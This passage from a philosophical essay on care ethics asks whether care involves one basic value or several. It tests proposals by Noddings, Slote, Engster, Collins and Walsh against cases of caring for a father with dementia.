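| Competence | Yes | No | No | No: part of responsiveness |
| Responsibility | Yes | No | Yes | No: produced by the other values |
| Respect | No | Yes | No | No: part of attentiveness and responsiveness |
| Empathy | No | No | Yes | No: part of attentiveness and responsiveness |
| Sensitivity | No | No | Yes | No: part of attentiveness and responsiveness |
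| Solidarity | In later work | No | Yes | Not considered |

The four values Randall keeps are exactly the four Held lists in her last chapter, on global justice, so he has given reasons for one of her lists rather than found a new one. He also overlooks solidarity, which she names among the priorities of care ethics. All four authors include attentiveness and responsiveness, which is some evidence that these are central, but weaker evidence than if each had found them independently, because Engster, Held and Randall all knew Tronto and Fisher's work.

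Some of the disagreement is only about classification. Randall leaves competence off his list but thinks it is necessary for good care. The authors are also listing different things, because Tronto asks what each phase of care needs to go well, Engster asks which virtues should guide a carer, and Held asks what makes a relation good.

Engster also defines care more narrowly, as directly helping people to meet vital biological needs, develop and keep basic capabilities, and avoid or relieve suffering. A stranger can do much of this in an afternoon, so it is not surprising that his list omits trust and mutual concern. Randall thinks this definition is too narrow for a feminist ethic, because it leaves Engster neutral about matters such as the symbolic importance of legalising same-sex marriage.

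This does not remove all of the disagreement. Suppose a patient with severe dementia trusts nobody. His nurse notices what he needs, takes responsibility for meeting those needs, washes him expertly and watches his face for signs of distress, so all four of Tronto's elements are present. By Randall's standard, the relation still lacks something, because the man doesn't expect her to treat him well. Held allows that when a patient is too ill to respond, the carer may have to sustain the relation alone, or even imagine one, so she might say that the nurse is doing all that good care requires. Randall and Held could agree on the facts of this case and still disagree about whether trust is part of what makes care good or something that good care usually brings about.

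This kind of disagreement is only weak evidence against a cluster. Bakers disagree about whether crust matters more than flavour, and whether texture is part of flavour, but this doesn't suggest that bread has only one good quality. The disagreement would be more worrying if nobody could give a reason for preferring one list to another, but these authors do, and some of their reasons are better than others.

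The disagreement is more damaging to the idea that care has a definite number of values. Two people could agree about everything the nurse should do and why, yet count four values or five depending on whether they treat competence as a separate value. This doesn't refute pluralism, which doesn't depend on the exact number.

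## Proposals to derive care from a single principle

A list of care values does not settle who has to provide care. Two people may agree that a frail man needs attentive help from someone he trusts, but disagree about whether his daughter, his son or the state owes it. Some philosophers have therefore looked for one principle from which the duties of care would follow.

Such a principle could justify those duties to people who don't already feel them. The philosopher Tom Regan asked what in care ethics could move anyone to consider individuals outside their existing relationships. It could also settle conflicts over whom to care for. Julian Franklin, another critic, complained that care ethicists had no rule for regulating compassion, and asked whether we should sympathise with the lion or the gazelle. Both were writing about animals, but *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare* (Engster, 2006) traces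 these problems to ambiguities in care ethics as a whole.

In *The Core of Care Ethics*, Collins (2015) argues that without a core commitment, care ethics is just a collection of statements by people who call themselves care ethicists, and nobody can tell whether a new claim belongs to it.

Suppose Helen, a teacher with a teenage son, has a father with dementia. He lives alone, forgets to eat and has twice left the gas on. He is calm with her and frightened of strangers. If she resigns, she can look after him all day, but she will lose much of her pension and struggle to support her son. Her brother lives just as near and earns more. A home-care agency could keep their father clean, fed and safe, though its staff would be strangers. Should Helen resign?

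### Starting from the relation or the motive

Nel Noddings held that relations are basic to human existence and that caring relations are basic to ethics. According to Halwani's *Care Ethics and Virtue Ethics*, Noddings starts from natural caring, such as a mother's wish to attend to her child. We remember such care and want to remain people who give it. When we lack the wish to help, this memory and this ideal of ourselves produce an "I must", which Noddings called ethical caring. She later considered the principle "always act so as to establish, maintain or enhance caring relations". She thought it true, but Collins points out that she raised it to show how little such a general statement can justify.

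Noddings would hesitate to tell Helen what to do. Engster (2004) recounts in *Care Ethics and Natural Law Theory* that, in her first book on the subject, she wrote that two people's conditions are rarely similar enough for one to declare that the other must do as she does. Still, her account of caring seems to favour resigning. The carer becomes engrossed in the other person, attending to him without judging him, and puts his goals in place of her own. Helen's father wants her with him. But she also has a caring relation with her son, and if she comes to resent her father, she may damage her relation with him too. The principle doesn't rank these relations or give her much reason to ask why her brother isn't the one resigning. Bubeck complained that a carer this selfless will not object to an unjust division of the work, and saw this idea of care as central to women's exploitation.

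Victoria Davion had a different worry, which Halwani takes up. A carer who adopts an evil person's goals and lets him transform her may become evil too. If Helen's father were a bigot who wanted her to drive away a Black care worker, and she were engrossed in him, she would help him do it. Davion concluded that a carer also needs integrity, and that caring therefore cannot be the only absolute moral value. Halwani discusses a friend who is determined to save her marriage to an abusive husband. He thinks we should support a friend's goals only if they are really good for her, and that we need something besides care, such as reason or integrity, to judge when to hold back.

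Noddings answers part of this in her later contribution to *A symposium on Michael Slote's The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2010). She says a carer sometimes has to refuse a need for the sake of others in the "web of care", while trying to move the relation in a healthier direction. She also accepts one absolute rule, never to inflict pain deliberately, which she thinks follows from a commitment to caring. On this view, Helen could refuse her father and go on looking after him.

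This may save the principle, but only if "caring relation" already means a morally decent one, and then we need to know what makes a relation decent before we can apply the principle. Davion's objection doesn't show that care itself contains several values, because integrity could be a value outside care that limits what carers may do, as a promise might.

Slote judges acts by their motives, holding in *The Ethics of Care and Empathy* (2007) that an act is wrong if and only if it expresses a lack of fully developed empathic concern for others. His main evidence is that our empathy tends to be strongest where we think our obligations are strongest. Most people think it worse to ignore a child drowning in front of them than to withhold a small donation that would save a distant child. They also want to rescue miners trapped underground now, even if the same money spent on safety equipment would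 save more lives later. Slote thinks empathy explains both judgments, because danger moves us more when we can see it or when it is happening now. Family ties and a shared life also strengthen empathy, so on his view we owe more to relatives and friends.

Nearly all of this favours Helen's father, whose fear she can see and whose history she shares. But her son has a similar claim, and Slote's criterion doesn't oblige her to resign. Keeping her job would be wrong if she did it because she would rather not think about her father, but it need not be wrong if she has taken in how frightened he is and finds him the best help she can.

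Slote's view is harder to apply if Helen does resign. He allows that people with far more empathy for distant strangers than is normal do more than duty requires, and that this is admirable. He also thinks that a wife attached to her husband in a bad relationship cares too much. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of his book points out that he gives no way of telling these cases apart, so Helen might be an example of either.

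John Cottingham, another contributor to the symposium, raises a deeper objection. Slote accepts that a father who feels nothing for his daughter still acts wrongly if he doesn't help her. So the act is wrong because the father lacks empathy that he ought to feel, or that a fully empathic person would feel. Cottingham asks why he ought to feel it. If the reason is that she is entitled to his care, or that people are happier in a society where they care for each other, then entitlement or happiness is the more basic value. Cottingham grants that justification has to stop somewhere, but Slote needs a reason for stopping at empathy, since he wants to justify our moral judgments as well as explain them.

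Slote's proposal also depends heavily on what "fully developed" means. People often empathise more with members of their own race. Slote replies that nobody has shown this bias to be natural, and that it might fade as people mature. The reviewer observes that someone who thinks distance is morally irrelevant could say the same about our weaker empathy for people far away. We seem to need an independent view of whom we ought to help before we can decide which biases a fully developed person would lose.

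### Starting from need

Bubeck limits care to meeting needs that people cannot meet themselves, and she does not require any particular emotional bond between carer and cared-for. Held describes her as generalising this into a moral principle of meeting needs that includes requirements of justice. Bubeck also wants adequate public funding for care. On this view, Helen's father needs someone to keep him fed and safe because he cannot do so himself, but it need not be Helen. If the agency meets his needs, she can keep her job. If there were no agency, the lack of public provision would be part of the problem.

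Ruddick gives an example that makes this verdict harder to accept. A father hands his small child to a day-care worker, and both adults hug and reassure the child. They do the same work, but the father's care may have a meaning beyond the work because it responds to an existing relationship. Similarly, when Helen cooks her father's supper, she may give him something that the agency's equally good supper does not.

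Held objects more directly that if care consists only in meeting needs, the carer in her example, who secretly wishes the child dead, does as well as any other. She calls this fatal to Bubeck's view. She thinks the motive would matter even if the child grew up as sensitive to other people's feelings as one could hope. She admits that she cannot argue for this in that discussion, and says only that a world in which carers act from good will is better.

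A defender of Bubeck could separate the quality of the care from the character of the carer. In an example from Collins, two people each drive an injured dog to the vet, and one arrives too late because of traffic. They deserve equal praise, although one gave better care. Conversely, Held's carer might give care as good as anyone's and deserve much less praise.

The child may still be missing something, because she mistakenly believes that her carer loves her. Most people would not choose such a childhood, even if they were certain never to find out the truth. Bubeck could count being loved among the child's needs, but a competent stranger cannot meet that need on request. Bubeck would then have to give up the idea that the agency's care is as good as Helen's.

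Held also worries that the principle comes too close to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is whichever produces the most well-being, counting everyone equally. If what matters is meeting needs, Helen's father is one needy person among millions, and she might do more good by teaching and giving money away. Bubeck's principle still differs from utilitarianism because it concerns needs rather than total well-being, and because she defines care by face-to-face contact. But Held objects to that restriction too, since someone in a rich country who helps to empower a person in a poor one may never meet her, and Held wants care to be able to guide that work.

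Engster also starts from need, but he tries to prove that we have a duty to meet it. He borrows a method from the philosopher Alan Gewirth, who looked for principles that people commit themselves to by acting, whatever they say they believe. In *Care Ethics and Animal Welfare*, the argument has five steps:

1. We can assume that people value survival, the development and use of their basic capabilities, and freedom from unwanted pain, unless they indicate otherwise.
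2. Everyone depends on others for these goods, certainly in childhood and usually again in illness, hardship or old age.
3. People in need therefore claim, at least implicitly, that others should help them.
4. In making this claim, they imply that capable people ought to help those in need when their other caring obligations allow it.
5. Since everyone has relied on this principle, everyone must accept it when others rely on it.

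Engster calls the conclusion the principle of consistent dependency. On this principle, people who accept care and then refuse to give any contradict themselves. But people don't have to help if helping would put them in significant danger, seriously compromise their long-term well-being or leave them unable to care for others who depend on them.

Helen once needed care herself, so by this argument her father has a valid claim on her. But losing her pension may seriously compromise her long-term well-being, and her son depends on her. She probably doesn't have to resign, but she does have to help in ways that require less sacrifice. Her brother has the same duty. Both would have it even if a stranger had brought them up, so they don't owe it as repayment. Engster has a separate principle for deciding who should provide care, which Collins quotes from his later book. Under this principle,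 people should deliver care at the most local and personal level possible, and help others to care for themselves where they can. This is a reason for the family to provide the care rather than the agency, but it doesn't favour Helen over her brother.

The third and fourth steps are the doubtful ones. A man who shouts for help in a river may be appealing to a principle, or he may be hoping for mercy. An appeal to principle is even harder to find in a baby's cry, yet infancy is the one time when everyone has certainly depended on care. Engster thinks infants' demands have something of the quality of a moral claim, but it is unclear why demands an adult made before she could reason should bind her.

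Engster also has to explain why we are committed to such a broad principle, rather than one that requires only parents and relatives to help. He answers that we cannot know in advance who will be able to help us, and that our carers need carers of their own. This is a good reply to anyone who would limit care to the family. But Engster himself narrows the principle to creatures who necessarily depend on human care, which excludes most animals. He thinks we should pull a drowning cat out of a pond, but that this is less than a duty unless we have made the cat dependent on us. So the duty depends on which principle we attribute to people when they ask for help, and people rarely specify one.

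Randall's complaint that Engster's theory is too narrow for a feminist ethic is weaker in Helen's case. The theory is neutral about Muslim women wearing a veil in public, for example, because wearing one does not directly affect people's ability to give or receive care. Helen's resignation plainly would affect that ability, and Engster's principle obligates her brother too. But the principle still doesn't explain what is wrong if the whole family assumes that a daughter will be the one to stop work. Held's insistence on examining care for traces of male domination is more useful here.

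### Collins's proposed core

Collins offers a principle that she thinks unifies what care ethicists already believe. In the brief version that she gives in *The Core of Care Ethics*, you have a responsibility when three conditions hold:

1. Someone has an important interest that is unfulfilled.
2. You are sufficiently capable of fulfilling it.
3. The most effective thing you could do to fulfil it would not be too costly.

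The responsibility is stronger if your most effective measure would also be less burdensome than anyone else's. Collins calls this the dependency principle and sums it up as "dependency relationships generate responsibilities".

She uses it to connect four claims from the literature: moral deliberation should involve sympathy and attention to particulars, relationships matter to the extent that they have value to the people in them, people should have caring attitudes, and people should perform caring actions. For each claim, she considers whether the principle yields some responsibilities of that kind, yields enough of them, and explains them correctly. The last test is the hardest because a principle could yield all the right responsibilities but explain them incorrectly.

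Care ethicists say that a man who lives near his lonely mother's rest home but never visits her has more reason to visit her than to visit the other residents. Collins can explain this by the mother's interest in seeing her own son, which only he can fulfil. The principle can even require people to form new relationships. Engster notes in a review of *The Core of Care Ethics* that if you are well placed to form a personal relationship that would fulfil someone's important interest, you have a duty to adopt the attitudes and take the actions that the relationship requires.

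Helen's responsibilities depend largely on how we describe her father's interests. If the interest is safety all day, resigning from her job might be the most effective thing she could do. Suppose that is too great a sacrifice. Then the third condition fails, and the brief version gives her no responsibility for his safety, even though she could easily arrange for the agency to come. We can avoid this result by dividing up his interests. The agency might be best placed to provide meals and washing, while only Helen and her brother can provide the company of someone he has known for decades. She should then keep her job and spend some evenings with him.

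The condition about cost has a worse consequence. Helen earns less than her brother, so it would cost less money for her to stop work than for him, and by that measure the weightier responsibility is hers. If women in general earn less than men, the principle will keep assigning care to women, who will then earn even less. Collins could avoid this by counting the unfairness of the arrangement as a cost, but the principle would then depend on a view about fairness that it doesn't supply.

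Engster thinks that the principle demands too much. Collins wants care to include more than meeting basic needs, and says that caring for a child might involve taking the child to church. Engster imagines a neighbour's child asking him for a lift to church while her mother is at work, on a morning when he had planned to watch sport. He is probably the best-placed person to take her, and it would be little trouble. It would be kind to do it, but he doubts that he has a duty. If he does, he may also have duties to help other neighbours climb mountains, build model aeroplanes and prune their roses. Collins replies to such worries that mature care lies between selfishness and selflessness. That is sensible advice, but it leaves open how important an interest must be before other people have to serve it.

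It is also unclear whether the principle is specific to care ethics. It is a version of the rescue principle, which utilitarian philosophers such as Peter Singer rely on heavily. Collins welcomes this and suspects that many more people are care ethicists than we think. But she wanted a core partly to tell what belongs to care ethics and what doesn't, and a principle that Singer could accept doesn't help much with that unless it is combined with her four claims.

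Engster suggests that care ethics may not need a core and could be a family of related ideas with no single feature in common. A theory could then count as more or less care-ethical depending on how many of Held's main themes it uses. This would be enough to classify theories, but Helen could not use it to work out what she owes her father.

A principle based on dependency also works only if people can recognise dependency. *Four paradigm cases of dependency in care relations* (2021) argues that theorists' moral views about care may influence which kinds of dependency they notice. The father's dependence is obvious, but it is easier to overlook that Helen will depend on someone else for money if she resigns. Kittay has emphasised this second kind of dependence, which arises when people do unpaid care instead of paid work.

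### Why many care ethicists distrust principles

Many care ethicists would object to all of these proposals because they think principles distract carers from the people in front of them. Noddings complained that people who use highly mathematical moral schemes become absorbed in the intricacies of a game and forget the plight of real people. If Helen spent the evening calculating whose measure would be least burdensome, her father could reasonably feel neglected.

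Collins agrees that sympathy should have a place in deliberation, but gives three reasons for not relying on it alone. First, sympathy is compatible with principles, and philosophers in several traditions recommend using both. Second, a person may feel equal sympathy for people whose needs conflict, as Helen may when she thinks of her father and then of her son. To decide between them, she may compare her situation with earlier ones, which means noticing the features they share. Third, principles should sometimes overrule sympathy. For example, a nurse dividing her time between patients may need to leave the one she feels for most.

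Reynolds (2016), in *Infinite Responsibility in the Bedpan*, draws a related conclusion from the experience of caring for a grandfather after a stroke. Reynolds argues that the work of care involves both responding to a unique person and applying principles that treat people as equals, two things philosophers have contrasted.

Slote says that caring people need not think about his criterion of right action while they are caring. Helen can visit her father because he is frightened, and the visit can still be right because of a principle she never thinks about. An objection to calculating at the bedside therefore doesn't count against Slote, or against anyone else who offers a principle only to explain what makes an act right.

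One of Held's arguments does apply to explanations. She suggests that the reason a child should honour a father is that this particular father is worth honouring. Giving that reason in full would mean describing their relationship over many years, which no general "if" clause could capture. *Caring for an Aged Mother* (2023) shows how complicated such a history can be. Its author is looking after an infirm mother with whom she has clashed all her life. She recognises the lasting effect of her mother's dedicated care, but came to see that this care was part of a conservative view of women's place, which she rejects.

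Held is right that "honour your father" leaves out most of what matters, but something general may still explain the duty. If Helen owes her father more because he sat up with her through an illness, then another daughter with exactly the same history presumably owes hers as much. The principle that covers both daughters might be too long to write down, and the same fact could count differently in another family, for instance if the father had used his help to control his daughter. This is a good reason to doubt that a short principle can explain the duty completely. A short principle could still identify the kind of fact that matters, such as an unmet interest, and leave the history to determine what that interest is.

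Noddings and Tronto made the opposite complaint, that principles general enough to be true are too empty to justify particular acts. Tronto's example was "one should care", which is no help to Helen. But Collins points out that not all general principles are this empty. Under Kittay's, for example, people should receive care according to their need and give it according to their capacity, with enough support from social institutions for carers to do the work. This principle may be mistaken, but it has a specific implication for Helen, that society owes her support if she has to give up her salary. Collins concludes only that care ethicists can allow for principles that justify acts, and does not claim in that discussion to have shown that they must.

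### One principle and many values

Care could contain several basic values even if one of these principles explained every duty of care. "Get enough of every nutrient" is a single rule, but extra iron doesn't make up for a lack of vitamin C. Similarly, "fulfil people's important interests" could cover safety, company and independence without making them versions of the same good. A monist might answer that all three matter because they are interests, but "interest" may simply be a general word for anything that is good for someone, as "nutrient" is for many different substances.

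The proposals leave plenty of room for this. Engster's definition of care mentions basic needs, capabilities and freedom from suffering. Slote counts making one's own decisions as part of a person's good, so someone with full empathic concern for Helen's father would care about what he decides as well as how he feels. Collins allows that a caring attitude can matter to someone as an expression of love, kindness or forgiveness. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* reviewer adds that it can matter to us that someone cares even when she can do nothing to help. Helen's father might be glad of her concern when she is stuck at school, for example. None of these authors shows that one of these goods is the source of all the others.

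But the more values a principle covers, the less likely it is to settle conflicts between them, which was one reason to want a single principle. The agency can keep Helen's father safe while she is teaching, but its staff frighten him. Collins gives needs more weight than other interests, but Helen's father may need both safety and freedom from fear. Her principle can explain why his children must address both needs, and it can help them divide the work. They would still need a way to compare the two needs to decide how much fear to accept for the sake of safety.

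## Conflicts within care as an argument for many values

Suppose Helen keeps her job, and a care worker called Grace comes from the agency for half an hour each morning. Helen's father has got used to Grace, but he refuses to wash. He says he has already washed, though he hasn't for two weeks. The skin in his groin is sore and starting to break, and if it becomes infected he could end up in hospital among strangers. When Grace runs the shower, he shouts, grips the door frame and tells her to get out of his house.

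Grace and a colleague could undress him and hold him while they washed him. His skin would heal, but they would have overruled him in his own home, he would be terrified and ashamed, and he might not let Grace in tomorrow. If she left him alone, he would get his way and go on trusting her, but the sore would get worse. Leaving him alone may not protect his dignity either. He used to shave every morning and never answered the door without a tie, and now his neighbour has stopped visiting because of the smell.

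If Grace tricks him by saying that Helen is taking him out to lunch, he may wash willingly and without fear, but he would be doing it for a false reason and would be angry if he knew. Helen could wash him herself, since he is calm with her. But he has never let his daughter see him naked, and both of them might find it hard to go back to being father and daughter afterwards. The kindest plan is probably to warm the bathroom, hand him a flannel and talk him through washing himself, which would also help him keep an ability he will otherwise lose. But that can take an hour, and on bad days he refuses anyway.

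### Walsh's argument

Walsh (2019), in *Caregiving and the Abuse of Power*, asks why carers who want the best for someone sometimes end up mistreating that person. Part of his answer is that they concentrate on one value in care and neglect the others. A year earlier he had argued that care ethicists should be value pluralists, from four premises:

1. Several values guide caregiving: quality of life, autonomy, dignity, personal development and nurturant relationships.
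2. Each of these matters in its own right.
3. Carers cannot always realise all of them together, and sometimes have to promote one at the expense of another.
4. Value pluralism gives us reason to expect such conflicts, and value monism does not.

Walsh uses "quality of life" to mean things such as relief from pain and the healing of wounds, so it is a reason to treat the sore. Autonomy includes the right to refuse treatment and help to live the life one wants, such as help with a weekly trip to the library. Care lacks dignity when it is demeaning or dehumanising. A caring relationship needs a carer who will not stop arbitrarily while the need remains, and it often involves trust, which takes time to develop. Personal development, which is missing from Walsh's later list, would be a reason to let Helen's father wash himself.

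The sociologist Karen Pyke recorded a real conflict of this kind. A woman called Florence pestered her husband to hire someone to keep his 91-year-old mother company and help her with bathing and housekeeping. The mother wanted no help, but Florence said it had to happen "whether she likes it or not". Walsh says Florence should have respected the refusal if other arrangements would have kept her mother-in-law well. If no other arrangement would have worked, Florence could still have let her help choose whom to hire.

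A carer can find it hard to notice that she is going too far. Grace might take the old man's elbow, then hold his wrist, then call a colleague, using slightly more force each time. Walsh rejects three rules for when to stop. "Use the least force that works" permits a great deal of force if the man resists hard enough. "Never use more than slight force" would prevent a parent from strapping a struggling child into a car seat. "Never cause distress" would rule out vaccinating a child who is afraid of needles. Sometimes Grace ought to give up on the wash, but Walsh doubts that anyone can specify exactly when.

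Walsh also discusses a nurse, interviewed by Eriksson and Saveman, who described holding patients with dementia by force to take specimens. The staff wanted the patients to get well, but forgot to treat them with dignity. Walsh allows that it may have been impossible to respect the patients' autonomy, but he thinks the staff misused their power because they also neglected dignity, which they could have respected while holding someone still. Similarly, if Grace has to wash Helen's father against his will, she can shut the door, keep a towel round him and tell him what she is about to do. This is a good practical reason to distinguish dignity from autonomy, since a carer who has to give up one may still be able to protect the other.

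As an argument against monism, though, Walsh's case depends mostly on the claim that each value matters in its own right. If this means that none of the five derives its worth from anything else, it already amounts to pluralism, and the conflicts add nothing to the argument. If it means only that good carers treat each of the five as important in itself, it is very plausible, but a monist can accept it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), a person can believe in a single basic value without recommending that people think about that value when making decisions. Grace may do more for the old man's well-being by considering his dignity and autonomy separately than by trying to calculate what would be best for him overall.

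### Conflict without plural values

A monist can easily explain why carers face conflicts. Even if only comfort mattered, Grace would have to choose between the old man's comfort this morning and his comfort next week, when the sore may be much more painful. If another client is waiting, she would also have to choose between the two men's comfort. Hurka (1996), a philosopher who has defended monists on this point, discusses both kinds of choice, in which the competing goods are all pleasures. So if Walsh means that a monist has no reason to expect conflicts, he is wrong.

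Walsh also argues that none of the values always comes first. He thinks clinicians should respect a patient's religious objection to a blood transfusion, which puts autonomy before quality of life. But he thinks they may refuse chemotherapy to a patient with advanced cancer who badly wants it if it would only do harm, which puts quality of life first. These examples are less convincing than they look, because a right to refuse treatment is not a right to receive any treatment one asks for. A rule that clinicians must always respect a competent adult's refusal would fit both cases. Helen's father is a better example for Walsh because Grace may have to override his refusal. Even so, one could justify overriding it on the grounds that dementia has reduced his autonomy, rather than that his health outweighs it.

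A monist can also explain why priorities change. The first wash in two weeks does a lot for the old man's well-being, while a seventh wash in one week does very little, so the case for overruling him weakens with each wash. Economists and philosophers call this diminishing marginal value. It could explain why Grace insists on a wash today and lets the matter drop tomorrow, even if only his well-being mattered.

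### Means to well-being, or parts of it

A monist has to say what the one value is and how it relates to Walsh's five. Well-being is the obvious candidate, and the five might all be means to it. People are usually happier when they make their own decisions, keep their abilities and trust those around them. But suppose Grace and a colleague wash Helen's father with the front door open, laughing about his body. He doesn't understand the jokes or notice the neighbours, and by noon he has forgotten it. If dignity matters only as a means to feeling well, nothing bad has happened to him, yet most people would think he had been wronged.

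A hedonist, who thinks that only pleasure and pain matter in the end, could say that this reaction is a useful habit, because carers who laugh at people who can't understand may eventually hurt someone who can. That is probably true, but it makes the wrong depend on what might happen to other people, when it seems to have been done to the man they laughed at.

Alternatively, dignity and autonomy could be parts of well-being, so that the old man's life goes worse when people laugh at him, whether or not he knows it. This is more plausible, but it gives up most of what the monist wanted. "Well-being", like "interest", may just be a general word for several goods, in which case a theory that makes it the only value is monist only in name, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out.

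Walsh considers a critic who says that the only value in care is meeting needs. He replies that people need dignity and autonomy as well as a good quality of life, so carers would still have to balance these needs. This is a good defence of his advice to carers, which he says does not depend on pluralism. But if carers would have to do the same balancing whether care has one value or many, the fact that they do it is not evidence for either view.

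For the parts of well-being to form a single value in a stronger sense, something has to explain why they all belong to it. One proposal is that each thing is good for a person because he wants it. This gives no clear answer about Helen's father, who spent sixty years wanting to be clean and presentable, and this morning wants to be left alone. We could count only his informed desires, meaning those he would have if he understood what was happening to his skin. The philosopher James Griffin, who defended a view of this kind, recognized that once we select among desires, the features of what people want may explain why it is good for them, which desire was supposed to explain. If the father's wish to be clean counts for more because being clean is good for him, then his wanting it isn't what makes it good.

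Monists can also object that a bare list doesn't explain why dignity and autonomy are values in care but punctuality is not. Patricia Marino has replied that an explanation is not better just because it uses fewer principles. If there are several basic values, a theory that reduces them to one is simpler but false. Her reply seems right, but it helps pluralists only if they have other evidence that there are several.

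### What Grace might regret

Suppose the sore becomes dangerous and Grace rightly decides to wash him by force. She may still regret it. The philosophers Michael Stocker and Bernard Williams took such regret as evidence for pluralism. If the two options differed only in how much of one value they contained, it would be odd to regret choosing the one with more. But if Grace has sacrificed his trust to protect his skin, she has reason to regret the loss, because healthy skin does not replace trust.

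Hurka replies that regret requires only a different instance of a good, not a different kind of good. Hooker (1996), who finds this convincing, explains it with two cases. If you could give someone either one pleasure or that pleasure plus another, and you give both, you can't sensibly regret not having given the first alone. But if you give one person ten units of pleasure when you could have given another person five, you can reasonably regret that the second person goes without, even if pleasure is the only value. Hurka thinks the same is true of pleasures that feel different, such as those of eating bagels and discussing philosophy.

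Stocker (1996) answered that the case of the two people already involves more than one value. He would not regret seeing the film *Fargo* at one cinema instead of another if the pleasure were the same. But a parent who must give most of his free time to a sick child may well regret neglecting the child's brother, because each child matters separately. Hurka thinks this begs the question. In his view, a theory is monistic if it gives one explanation of why all good things are good, and "because it is a pleasure" could explain why each child's pleasure is good.

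This dispute doesn't settle Grace's case, since her dilemma is about one man. Hurka could say that calm and physical comfort feel different, so she can regret upsetting him without thinking that calm is a separate basic value. In a commentary for BEARS, an online philosophy review service, McIntyre suggests that this kind of answer wouldn't satisfy a pluralist. A reader who rightly chooses an Edith Wharton novel over a volume of Wharton's stories may regret missing the particular pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. On this view, the reader regrets missing that kind of pleasure, not just another instance of pleasure.

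Hurka has shown that regret alone does not prove pluralism. But his examples all concern pleasures, and Grace's regret may not be about pleasure. She might still regret overruling the old man even if he had calmed down at once and forgotten it. A monist would have to say that this regret is misplaced or expand the single value to include having one's refusals respected.

Elizabeth Anderson and Christine Swanton offer pluralists a better argument, that different values call for different responses. It makes sense to promote someone's health by hurting him a little now to spare him more pain later. Respecting his decisions doesn't work this way. Grace could not excuse forcing the man into the shower on Monday by pointing out that he would then be well enough to refuse more things on Friday. A monist could reply that carers do more good in the long run if they treat refusals as limits. But this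 makes respect for the man's refusal a policy for producing good results, when it seems to be something Grace owes him this morning.

### Choosing without a common unit

If the values in care differ in kind, it may seem that Grace can only choose between them arbitrarily. The philosopher Ruth Chang distinguishes two ideas that people often confuse. Values are incommensurable if they can't be measured precisely in a common unit. They are incomparable if no comparison holds between them, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good.

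Carers can reason about clear cases without a common unit for comparing values. Grace can't measure trust against healed skin, but she can still say that avoiding ten minutes of distress matters less than preventing a fatal infection and more than washing slightly greasy hair. In cases between these extremes, she may not know which option is worse, and some pluralists, including Isaiah Berlin, accept that certain conflicts have no rational solution.

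Pluralists disagree about how people compare values without a common unit. Many of them appeal to practical wisdom, the ability of an experienced and virtuous person to see what to do. This account fits what we know of good nurses, but it doesn't explain what they see. Chang proposes that we compare values in terms of a more comprehensive "covering value" that has them as parts. Good care might be such a value. Grace would then ask which option was better care overall, and health, dignity and trust would all count towards the answer.

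Care would then be a single value that contains several others, much as it is for Held. This would still be a pluralist view, provided that care gets its worth from the values it contains and not the other way around. The difficulty is explaining how much each of those values counts. A martini is by definition a certain proportion of gin to vermouth, but no definition fixes the right proportion of health to trust.

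### Goods that care aims at, and ways of caring well

Walsh's five values, like Ruddick's three demands, are mostly goods that care aims at, whereas the items on Tronto's and Held's lists are ways of caring well. Either kind of list could contain several basic values even if the other kind did not.

If the old man's comfort were the only good at stake, Grace would still need to be attentive, competent and responsive to secure it. Someone who thought attention and skill each valuable for their own sake could find several basic values in how she cared, though she was aiming at only one good. Conversely, there might be only one basic way of caring well, such as responding to what a person needs, and it might serve his health one day and his dignity another. So even if Walsh is right, it doesn't follow that Held's cluster contains more than one basic value.

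Two of Walsh's five are hard to classify. Dignity depends partly on how carers do their work, and a trusting relationship can be both an aim of care and a way of caring well. So if his argument showed that dignity and trust were basic values, we would learn something about ways of caring, but little about competence or attentiveness.

### Values outside care

Barbara Houston warned about a different kind of monism. Applebaum reports that Houston saw three dangers in reclaiming care as an ethic for women: supposing that only women can have the womanly virtues, treating women's moral values as good whatever the context, and "moral monism", the view that only these values have intrinsic worth. Houston reminded her readers that "caring is not the only value: freedom is important too". Someone can agree with this and still think that care is a single value.

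The autonomy on Walsh's list is that of the person who receives care, whereas Houston worried about women who lose their own freedom by caring for others. If Helen gave up work to look after her father, she might satisfy all five of Walsh's values, and Houston could still object.

Applebaum thinks that care is always good in a way, even in such cases, although it can sometimes be wrong to give it. She draws on the philosopher W. D. Ross, who held that a duty keeps its moral force when another duty outweighs it. For example, we always have some reason to keep a promise, even when we ought to break it. Applebaum has in mind a friend whose devotion is admirable, but whose partner, she suspects, is abusing and exploiting her.

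### Care as a thick concept

Chadha-Sridhar (2023), in *Care as a Thick Ethical Concept*, begins with a similar tension. Feminists have described care as work that unjust societies impose on women, while care ethicists treat it as an ideal. Chadha-Sridhar argues that care is one thick concept, like courage, rather than two concepts, one for the practice and one for the value. One reason is that people who call someone caring usually describe and approve of her at the same time. Another is that the value arises from the practice, and nobody can fully understand the practice without knowing how people value it.

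The descriptive part of the concept resembles Collins's account of caring for someone, except that the carer must intend, at least in part, to meet a need and not just to serve an interest. Walsh is stricter and says a carer who harms someone through lack of skill has failed to care, however good her intentions.

We usually approve of care, but not always. Chadha-Sridhar imagines doctors who treat the perpetrators of a genocide so that they can go on killing efficiently. The doctors are caring for these people, and almost everyone would condemn them for it. In another example, one partner does all the caring in a relationship and mostly enjoys it, and an observer may not be able to decide whether this is good or bad.

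According to Chadha-Sridhar, the verdict depends on whether the care met the need, how the carer went about it, and whether it contributed to a larger injustice. If Grace washes the old man by force, she meets his need in a bad way. If the agency underpays her and gives her no time to coax him, her work may also be part of an unjust arrangement, even if she is gentle.

Care is still fairly unified on this account, since every case involves an intention to meet needs and we approve of care unless something counts against it. But we can't infer from this how many basic values care contains. Honesty is a thick concept too, and it may be only one value. A monist could accept everything Chadha-Sridhar says about care and add that results, manner and wider effects all matter because they affect people's well-being.

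The thick concept may also be unnecessary for explaining how care can be both an ideal and unjust, since Held's comparison with courts and justice already explains this. We condemn the doctors for helping people commit murder, and that help would be wrong even if it had consisted of repairing trucks. Applebaum could say that treating a wound is still good in a way, but that the killing far outweighs it. Chadha-Sridhar considers a similar answer, that the care is good in itself and only the larger scheme is bad, but wants our view of care to let us object to care that is complicit in evil. The doctors are to blame on both accounts, which differ mainly over whether the murders count as a defect in the care.

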